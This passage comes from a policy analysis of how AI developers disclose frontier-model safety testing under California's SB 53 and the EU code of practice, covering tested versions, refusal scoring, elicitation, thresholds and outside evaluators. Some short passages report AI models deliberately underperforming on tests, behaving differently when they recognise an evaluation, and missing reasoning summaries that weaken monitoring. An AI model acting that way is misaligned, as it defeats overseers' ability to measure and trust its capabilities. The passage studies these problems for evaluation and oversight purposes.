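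OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the company was not keeping its promise, "the public deserves to know". A fine-tuned o3-mini would have been more dangerous than the released model, so leaving it out could have made the tests understate the risk.

### What SB 53 says about versions

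SB 53 lets a large developer summarise its assessments of "catastrophic risks from the frontier model" without naming the version it tested. The law also does not explicitly require the developer to have tested the version it is releasing.

The phrase "the frontier model" probably doesn't restrict developers to tests of the model they are about to deploy, though a strict reader could argue that it does. The assessment has to be about risks from the released model, but tests of a checkpoint can be evidence about those risks, just as crash tests of a prototype are evidence about a car. The Legislature also used the word "version" in the same subdivision, where it requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but did not use it for the tests.

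A large developer can create a stricter duty for itself, because it must comply with its own framework. If Larkfield were large enough and had promised in its framework to test the final model, relying on the six-week-old checkpoint would break the law. The compliance requirement gives developers some reason to keep such promises vague.

The remaining protection is the rule against "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which applies to every frontier developer. It covers statements, so a company that published no test results could hardly break it by failing to name a checkpoint. But a statement can mislead by omission. If Larkfield writes that "Lark 2 scored 48%", most readers will wrongly assume that the released model took the test and that it tried to answer the questions. The omission behind the second assumption looks material, because it hides a result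 that might have put the model over the biology threshold.

Larkfield could reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable, which the statute accepts as a defence. The defence would be fairly strong for the checkpoint if Larkfield had compared it with the final model and found little difference. It would be weak for the refusals, because anyone who looked through the answers would have seen 50 of them. The rule can therefore apply to the worst omissions, but only after someone discovers them, and a reader of the report cannot tell that a version is missing.

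### What the EU code says about versions

In the EU code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues note that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a signatory assesses a risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create that risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Larkfield therefore could not assess only the version that refuses requests.

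Several other provisions bear on the tested version:

- Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- They must also have the resources to find and fix refusals that might lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates", which is exactly what happened in Larkfield's test.
- In the Model Report, the signatory must describe how the scores compare "across the model versions" and across test settings.
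- It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full ability.

The code does not explicitly require signatories to name the checkpoint behind each score. Scores would be hard to compare across versions without that information, but a signatory could try to describe the checkpoint only as, for example, "a near-final version". The AI Office would then have to ask which checkpoint it was. The random samples of answers in the Model Report would rarely reveal that they came from an old checkpoint.

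Under the code, signatories don't have to repeat parts of a model's previous assessment that are "still appropriate", so tests on checkpoints may count. But the safety margin they allow when judging a risk must take account of "capability improvements after the time of assessment". For Lark 2, some of the 12-point gap would have to cover any capabilities the model gained in its last six weeks of training.

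A signatory can also rely on a different model as a reference if the new one is "similarly safe or safer". It must justify the comparison in the Model Report, and for this purpose "model" means a single version. If Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5, with the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 release as its reference, it would have to say which configuration it meant. A comparison with the configuration that lacks safeguards would be much easier to pass. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as safe, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

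The code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) also requires developers to update a model's documentation for "updated versions of the same model" and to keep the earlier documentation. These records would let an official work out later which version was current when a test took place.

A signatory has to publish little of this, so it could tell the AI Office exactly which version it tested and leave that out of its system card.

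### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers often say more about which version they tested than SB 53 requires. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic described the tested version for some safety results in four 2026 releases.

| Developer and model | Test | Description of the tested version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks | The main model, without the safeguards used in production |
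| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Hidden malicious instructions, by the firm Gray Swan | A "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Deception and sabotage, by Apollo Research | A "near-final, representative version" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on outside targets, by the UK AI Security Institute | "Astra" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biology | "Astra", with scores also adjusted for refusals |
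| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Deliberate underperformance | A mixture of four snapshots |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Influence campaigns | The helpful-only and fully trained versions, separately |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Chemical and biological risk | Includes a judgement on the "unsafeguarded" Mythos 5 |

These descriptions are more precise about safeguards than about checkpoints. None of them identifies a checkpoint by name or date, although OpenAI did so for o1. "Near-final" and "representative" are OpenAI's judgements, and a reader cannot tell what changed in the model after Apollo tested it.

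OpenAI's biology results show how much the scoring of refusals can affect a test result. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. Without refusals, the score would probably fall between the two, since the model would have got some of those 16 extra questions wrong. OpenAI published both scores and treated the model as having reached its "High" level for biology. Larkfield had the same problem but reported only the lower score.

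Comparisons with older models are harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that its figures for them may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so the GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may differ slightly from the model customers first received. In the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI specifies that Astra had safeguards enabled but doesn't say in its account of the test whether Sol did. If Sol had none, some of the improvement would come from the safeguards rather than the new model.

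Even an outside evaluator may be unsure how closely the version it tests matches the released product. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. The institute warned that this could weaken monitoring "if this remains the case" after deployment, which suggests it did not know whether the released version would have the same problem.

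Anthropic's approach to Opus 4.6 has a different drawback, because it pools transcripts from several versions of the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi quotes Anthropic's account of a search for signs that the model had deliberately done badly on dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic found no explicit cases in 1,000 transcripts drawn from the final snapshot, a helpful-only one and two partly trained ones. Pooling is a sensible way to look for a problem that might appear at any stage of training. But without a breakdown, readers cannot tell how many of the transcripts came from the final model, so the result is weak evidence about that model.

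The results for Opus 5 are easier to use because Anthropic distinguishes between the versions it tested. It reports that the helpful-only version was well short of being able to run an influence campaign on its own, and that the fully trained version kept refusing to try. The helpful-only result would still hold if someone bypassed the refusals. Anthropic also distinguishes between its own chat service and access for programmers, which lacks the chat service's standing safety instructions. Those instructions made the model handle harmful requests better.

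For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The number of versions keeps growing after release. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had added appendices to the Astra card for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for always-on agents that run on Astra. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests. The public version refuses to write working demonstrations of security flaws, so a test of one version would not reliably show how the other behaves.

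Benchmark scores outside the safety sections also depend on the test set-up. Fortune (2026) found that a draft of OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer ARC Prize benchmark, as 98.6%, while the published version listed it as 99.99%. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal and that ARC Prize had independently measured 99.9%, though ARC Prize got that figure only with a particular set-up.

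## Whether outsiders can check a threshold claim

Even if Larkfield had tested the released version of Lark 2 with its refusals switched off, a biologist reading the system card could not have judged whether the model was below the biology threshold, because the company published only a score and a conclusion.

### What a reader needs

To check a threshold claim, a reader needs to know:

- how the developer defines the threshold, including what the model would have to do and for whom;
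- what the test involved, with sample questions and the rules for marking;
- the score, and how many questions or participants it came from;
- the cut-off, and whether the developer fixed it before seeing the score;
- the elicitation, including the tools and the number of attempts that the testers allowed;
- the judgement that leads from the score to the conclusion, including any results that pointed the other way.

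Thresholds are harder to define in biology than in cybersecurity. A model can find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. But the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio explains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that someone who wants to make a biological weapon must also get materials and equipment and do the laboratory work. SecureBio warns that policymakers may be caught off guard by what should count as dangerous. Larkfield's 200 questions test knowledge of laboratory procedures, while its threshold is about making a weapon, so the company should have explained why the test results are good evidence about whether a model meets the threshold.

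It matters when a developer chooses its cut-off, because several are usually defensible. Larkfield based its 60% cut-off on the scores of biologists with doctorates. Suppose it had also given the questions to novices, who averaged 35%. Lark 2's score of 48% is below the biologists' figure but above the novices', so if Larkfield chose between the two after the test, it could choose which conclusion to report.

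Elicitation can change a score just as much. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking challenge on each try. If the tries are independent, it has a 72% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 12 tries (1 − 0.9^12). A developer could honestly report either figure, but the second is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own thresholds, which may have several tiers. Larkfield's threshold covers expert-level help for a novice. A rival could set its threshold at replacing a whole team of specialists, so the same model could exceed Larkfield's threshold but not the rival's. A reader who compared only the two companies' conclusions would be misled, even though both were true.

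SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This requirement could eventually lead developers to use common tests or cut-offs. For now it does little to help outsiders check a threshold claim, because the law names no standard and only requires developers to describe their approach.

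If Larkfield were large enough to be required to summarize its risk assessment, it might write: "We tested Lark 2's knowledge of laboratory procedures and found that it does not reach our biology threshold." This arguably summarizes an assessment and its result, though it omits even the score. A court might expect more, but the statute contains few criteria for judging a summary. The Legislature also did not require developers to publish a cut-off, their elicitation methods or the reasoning behind their conclusions.

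SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write, so outsiders can check a developer's claims more easily when its framework is precise. Larkfield would break the law if it promised a 60% cut-off and then used 70%, but almost any decision would be consistent with a promise only to "consider all relevant evidence". The wording of OpenAI's framework is central to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex for a similar reason.

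Even a precise threshold may not be fixed in advance. Developers have 30 days to publish changes to a framework, so a developer could raise a threshold after seeing a model's score and explain the change after releasing the model.

### What the EU code requires

Signatories to the EU code also choose their own thresholds, but they must tell the AI Office much more about them. A signatory's framework must describe and justify its acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These include systemic risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds, and the framework must outline the safeguards needed at each tier.

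Samwald and colleagues added a useful requirement that signatories forecast their progress. For each risk that has tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. If Larkfield had forecast that it would pass its biology tier by the autumn, and its autumn model then scored well below the cut-off, the AI Office would have good reason to ask whether the forecast or the test was wrong.

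The code makes it harder to move a cut-off unnoticed, because every update to a framework must have a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. An official can compare that date with the date of the test. But the code doesn't guarantee that the cut-off was set before the test, because a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the signatory may have finished most of its tests by then.

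Appendix 3.2 of the code sets a standard for elicitation. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the way the signatory expects people to use it. The examples include:

- giving the model more computing time on each question;
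- adjusting limits on how often testers can query it;
- adding scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and work through a task in steps;
- giving it tools;
- fine-tuning it;
- improving the prompts.

The standard therefore depends on whom the threshold is about. A test of whether a model helps novices should include at least the jailbreaks novices could find online. If the threshold concerns well-funded teams, testers should assume attackers can build their own tools and pay for a lot of computing time.

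Signatories can also run "lighter-touch" evaluations during a model's development, and these don't have to meet the standard. They are meant to show when a fuller assessment is due, so one that fails to bring out the model's capabilities could delay that assessment. The risk is smaller at release because the signatory must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

The Model Report covers most of the remaining items on the list, so an AI Office official could check Larkfield's claim fairly well. A biologist outside the office would still depend on what Larkfield chose to publish.

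### What developers publish about elicitation

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked at one model from each of eight developers and compared what the developer had reported about it with the standard in Appendix 3.2. The table shows the methods it found for two kinds of test.

| Developer and model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests | Cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|
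| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts, tools, prompts revised after failures, helpful-only versions | Flexible limits on the model's output, scaffolding, tools |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | No method tied to these tests | 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, tools |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt engineering | Scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering, 10 to 50 attempts |
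| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI also reported using scaffolding, prompting and special training, such as helpful-only versions, "where relevant", but did not specify for which tests. A reader therefore could not tell whether a biology score for GPT-5 came from a version that might refuse to answer. Anthropic linked its methods to particular kinds of test, and OpenAI could probably have done the same without revealing much.

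The comparison is better evidence of what developers disclose than of how well they test. The five developers with no entries may have used good methods without disclosing them, and a developer that lists every method may have used each one badly. The table also can't show whether anyone broke the code, because Google and xAI released their models before the EU duties began in August 2025, Meta never signed, and signatories have to give these details only to the AI Office.

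More disclosure does not always make a test repeatable. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depended on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula said this was common in the industry. It also found that Anthropic's card gave more information about comparisons between models than the OpenAI and Google cards it had reviewed.

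### The claim about Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents one model in two configurations, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about the previous model, it depends on whether the model would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy, so anyone comparing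 judgements on different models has to check that Anthropic used the same definition.

Part of the evidence for Mythos 5.2 comes from an exercise in which people used the model to work on one of two scenarios. One was about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other was about rare earths. Graders then scored their reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card:

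- no report, for this model or earlier ones, had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility;
- graders estimated that it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce the reports without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5;
- 13 of the 16 bacteriophage participants and 14 of the 16 rare-earth participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

The next table sets this exercise against the list of what a reader needs.

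| Item | What is public | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The kind of expertise the model would have to replace | How much of it the model would have to replace |
| Test | The scenarios, the participants' task and the use of graders | The graders' expertise and judgement |
| Score | The best feasibility score, the time estimates and the participants' answers | Whether other graders would have agreed |
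| Cut-off | No number that would have triggered the threshold | Whether Anthropic settled on a standard beforehand |
| Elicitation | The teams' "significant operational issues" with products and tools | How much better they would have done without these problems |
| Judgement | The strengths and weaknesses that Anthropic saw in the model | How it weighed them against each other |

The estimated time saved rose by 79% from one model to the next, while the feasibility scores stayed low. If the participants' 16 hours amounted to two working days, they worked about 7.5 times as fast as they could have without the model. Someone who saw only that figure would be much more worried than someone who saw only the feasibility scores. Anthropic had good reason to give feasibility more weight, since working faster doesn't help a team much if its plan won't work.

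The participants' answers are weaker evidence than they look, because each person was guessing how they would have done without the model. A human uplift study would have had a second group try the task without the model.

Anthropic seems to have relied more on a list of the model's weaknesses than on any single score. In September, it ruled out CB-2 for Claude Opus 5.5 partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. In November, it reported that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For instance, the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overstated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

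This is a sensible way to judge a model that might replace an expert, because experts are valuable largely for their judgement. However, it is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic could make checking easier by publishing a list of the disqualifying weaknesses before it tests a model, and saying how many would have to disappear before it treated the model as CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2. But he asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and describes such decisions as "ultimately" based on "vibes", though he thinks most turn out well. He also doubts that Anthropic's method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability, which might happen when someone finds a way around the weaknesses of existing models.

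The two criticisms need different solutions. A cut-off fixed in advance would let outsiders check the decision, but it wouldn't help much with a sudden jump, because the developer would have based the cut-off on how people used earlier models. Better elicitation would help more with a jump. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, Anthropic said the teams' operational problems did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. The exercise may therefore have understated how much the model could help a well-resourced attacker, who could fix such problems.

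A number can make it easier for outsiders to dispute a threshold judgement, as the same system card shows. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In September it said its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of research. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold, citing a report by METR, an AI evaluator. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate doesn't settle the question, but readers can see how close it is to a doubling. Outsiders who doubt the biology judgement have no such figure to compare it with.

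The review of the Mythos 5.1 judgement also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but finds the evidence thin. It estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main evaluations, with only three commenting on chemical weapons. It also questions whether an automated test on designing RNA sequences drew out the model's full ability. People were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens of text, which would cost $50. At the review's estimate of $150 to $250 an hour, a person's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much. The review puts the gap in resources at 2 to 10 times, perhaps because it counts the model's other resources. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget, and Anthropic could settle this by publishing how the score changes as the budget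 grows.

Another doubt about elicitation is that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit shows why Appendix 3.2 asks signatories to guard against deception by the model, but it was about alignment, not biology, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2 held back in the weapons exercise.

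*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic adds protections before a model has clearly crossed CB-2. It suggests keeping the main thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. Google already uses similar alert thresholds, one of which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in 2025. With warning levels, outsiders would see when a model was approaching a main threshold, but they would still need to know how the developer measured each level.

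### The case against publishing more

The best reason to withhold test details is that some are dangerous. The reports from the Mythos 5.2 exercise could contain ideas that a weapons team could develop. Even a detailed account of the model's mistakes might help an attacker, because it would show which steps still needed a human expert. Elicitation details are dangerous too, because anyone could use a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals.

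This argument applies to only part of the list. An attacker gains very little from learning that ten experts graded the reports, that the cut-off for feasibility was 6 out of 10, or that testers used a helpful-only model with five attempts at each question. For the dangerous parts, the review of Mythos 5.1, much like McCaslin and colleagues, proposes that an outside assessor see all the unpublished evidence and publish a conclusion.

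Developers also want to protect trade secrets, which SB 53 allows them to redact. Questions written by specialists are expensive, and good scaffolding can give a company an advantage over its rivals, so developers have a fair reason to keep the questions and software private. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a cut-off, however. The public has an interest in knowing how close a company's next model is to needing costly safeguards, even if the company worries that a published cut-off would show this.

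The third objection is that publishing a test can ruin it. Once the questions are online, they may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores would then partly reflect memorization. This would usually make a model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution but would soon give developers reason to dismiss high scores. A dishonest developer could also train its model to fail those questions.

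OpenAI has a test that depends on secrecy in this way. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how the company collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The test would be useless if the model had already seen the results. But the secrecy can be temporary. Once the academics publish, OpenAI could release the old questions with the model's predictions and use new experiments for the next model.

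None of the three objections justifies keeping the cut-off secret until after the test. A better objection is that a fixed number can be too rigid. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on OpenAI's laboratory test, one for each way of counting refusals, fell on either side of the company's indicative threshold. A company that applied its cut-off mechanically to the lower score would have reached the wrong decision. OpenAI published the threshold and both scores, and still used its judgement. Larkfield could have done the same with its 60% cut-off, and readers could then have asked why it trusted the 48% score more than the 64% score.

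## Outside evaluators, redactions and audits

Some of the evidence for a threshold claim has to stay private, so the public can check the claim only by relying on an outside evaluator who has seen the evidence. The EU code usually requires signatories to bring one in, while SB 53 leaves the choice to the developer. Since SB 53 passed, lawmakers in Illinois and Congress have proposed or adopted stricter checks than California's.

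### Testing a model and auditing its developer

An outside evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks and measuring how well it does them. An auditor examines the developer, usually by reading its framework, asking for its records and checking whether it did what it promised.

An outside evaluator and an auditor can reach opposite conclusions about the same release. An evaluator who tested Lark 2 with its refusals switched off would probably have got a score near 64% and told Larkfield that its biology claim was wrong. An auditor might have found nothing wrong. If Larkfield's framework set the cut-off at 60% and didn't cover refusals, the company followed its own rules when it ran the test, got 48% and released the model.

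Audits can also catch problems that tests miss. If Larkfield had promised to test its final model but tested an older checkpoint instead, an auditor could discover this by comparing the dates of the test and the last training run. An evaluator who received only the final model would have no reason to ask which version the company had tested.

Either kind of check is worth little if the outsider depends too heavily on the developer to risk upsetting it. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that create them, and lists conflicts of interest among the problems California is now dealing with. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The comparison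 holds for payment, since companies pay their accountants too, but an AI auditor would mostly check a developer against the developer's own rules, while accountants check a company's books against shared standards.

### What SB 53 requires

Two provisions of SB 53 deal with outside evaluators, and both apply only to large frontier developers. These developers must summarise in the transparency report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They must also describe in their frameworks how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards.

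Neither provision requires a developer to use an outside evaluator. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) makes this clear by adding "if any" to its description of the duty to report evaluators' involvement. If Larkfield were large enough for the duty to apply, it could comply by writing "No third parties were involved."

That sentence would be much more informative than "External experts contributed to our assessment", which could describe a month of testing by a government institute or an hour's call with a paid consultant. The statute does not define a third-party evaluator or require one to be independent, and legislators dropped the draft clauses on evaluators' access. The main limit on such wording is the rule against materially false or misleading statements, which Larkfield would risk breaking if it described an hour's call as "extensive external testing".

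*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the law risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases. It cites the governor's working group in support. The argument is persuasive because California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, will usually start from documents the developer wrote. If those documents show no sign of a violation, the state will probably learn of it only from a whistleblower, a leak or an accident.

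### Redactions

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

If Larkfield's framework included ten sample questions from the biology test, the company could black them out, explain that they might help someone make a weapon, and keep the original. It would not need approval or have to send the state an unredacted copy. The five-year rule is still useful, because an investigator who later doubted the explanation could check it against the original.

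These rules are easy to avoid in a transparency report. A large developer has to publish only summaries of its risk assessments, so Larkfield could leave the questions out when writing the report. That would not be a redaction, so these rules would not require Larkfield to justify the omission or keep the questions.

Redactions are likely to matter more in frameworks, because SB 53 requires every framework to cover ten subjects. One is how the developer protects the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its unreleased models from theft. A developer can't skip that subject, so it has to redact any sensitive details and explain why.

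### What the EU code requires

Signatories to the EU code must run their own tests and also have independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 requires these evaluators to have expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. They must also have suitable security and agree to protect confidential information.

Under the code, a signatory may go without an outside evaluator for a risk only if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk, or if the signatory searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A signatory that fails to appoint an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

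The second exception is reasonable while there are so few qualified evaluators, but it is open to abuse. Larkfield could offer so little time or money that no qualified evaluator applied, then tell the AI Office that it couldn't find one. However, Larkfield would have to justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report, and the office could then ask what terms it had offered.

Measure 3.5 requires signatories, after releasing a model, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including the one with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to this requirement. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing customers' data. These commitments could do more for the public than the Model Report, which signatories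 only have to show to the AI Office. For example, a biologist with access to Lark 2 without its refusals could run her own test and publish the score.

The code is weaker on audits. It requires signatories to review at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, but they can do the review themselves.

### The UK institute and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The clearest recent case of an outside body supporting a threshold claim came from neither set of rules. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can do either of two things without step-by-step human help:

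- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems in the real world;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Some coverage made the August statement sound firmer than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that Astra had "hit" a critical threshold. OpenAI did later apply the rating to both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

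On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute concluded that its own results supported the rating for both models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that each model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run it completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first doesn't weaken the evidence, because the threshold concerns what a model is able to do. The other two do, because a well-defended company would have people watching for intruders. The result also applies mainly to the second part of OpenAI's definition, since a simulated network can't show whether a model could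 break into many critical systems in the real world.

Even so, this is much better support than OpenAI could have given itself, because the institute is part of a government department and has no product to sell. The institute also said it expects to test other companies' models, which would let readers compare them on the same network.

The OpenAI case is also easy because the company was claiming that its models were dangerous, which an evaluator can confirm by watching a model succeed. Larkfield claimed that Lark 2 was not dangerous. Even if an outside evaluator had also got a low score, the model might have done better with other tools or more attempts. An evaluator needs to do much more work on elicitation to support a claim like Larkfield's, which is the kind that lets a developer release a model without extra safeguards.

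OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra was online by 4 September, so its first readers waited almost three months for the institute's report. A delay like this does less harm when the developer has already assumed the highest level of risk. If OpenAI had rated the model below "Critical" and the institute had disagreed in December, customers would have relied on a false claim for those months.

### Later measures

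Several later measures deal with outside checks on frontier developers. The table compares what an outsider would have to verify under each.

| Measure | Status | Developers covered | What an outsider must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Revenue above $500 million | Each year, whether the developer complied with its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million | Nothing |
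| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No apparent duty on frontier developers to hire an auditor | Nothing, unless a developer opts for an audit |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Federal bill | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Each year, whether the developer complied |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing verification | Federal bill | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Whether the developer's risk management is good enough |

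#### Illinois and New York

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors will confirm that companies comply with "their own standards".

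California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 in 2025, though its audits would have started in 2030 and the Illinois audits start in 2028. The Illinois audits have the same weakness as any compliance audit. If Larkfield were large enough to be audited and had promised only to "consider all relevant evidence" about biology, an auditor could confirm that it had done so and the claim about Lark 2 would still be wrong. Annual audits might give developers another reason to keep their promises vague.

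New York's RAISE Act does not require audits. Large developers will have to register with the state, name a responsible contact and help pay for running the scheme, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The state will know whom to ask about a threshold claim, but the Act does not require anyone outside the company to check the claim first.

The Illinois audits could also help California enforce SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If a developer writes one framework for all three states, its auditor will be checking the same promises that SB 53 obliges it to keep, so any broken promise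 the auditor finds is probably also a violation of California's law.

#### California's laws of September 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. The governor's office described the laws as the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* goes further, suggesting in its headline that the laws make audits compulsory.

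The laws do not appear to require frontier developers to hire an auditor. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a "state-recognized AI auditing framework" like those in Connecticut and Virginia, and says that third-party audits "may become" more important to compliance. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether to require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. His request suggests that the new laws leave those questions open.

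A registry and a set of standards could still matter to frontier developers. If legislators tried again to require audits, having both would weaken the old objection that the field was not ready. Johnson reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious proposal is a federal bill from July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says the bill, H.R. 9925, could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on the same subjects.

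The bill sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI development, both measured over three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that frontier developers of every size would have to include risk assessments in their transparency reports. SB 53 requires this only of large developers, so under the bill Larkfield, with revenue of $400 million, could no longer leave out its biology test.

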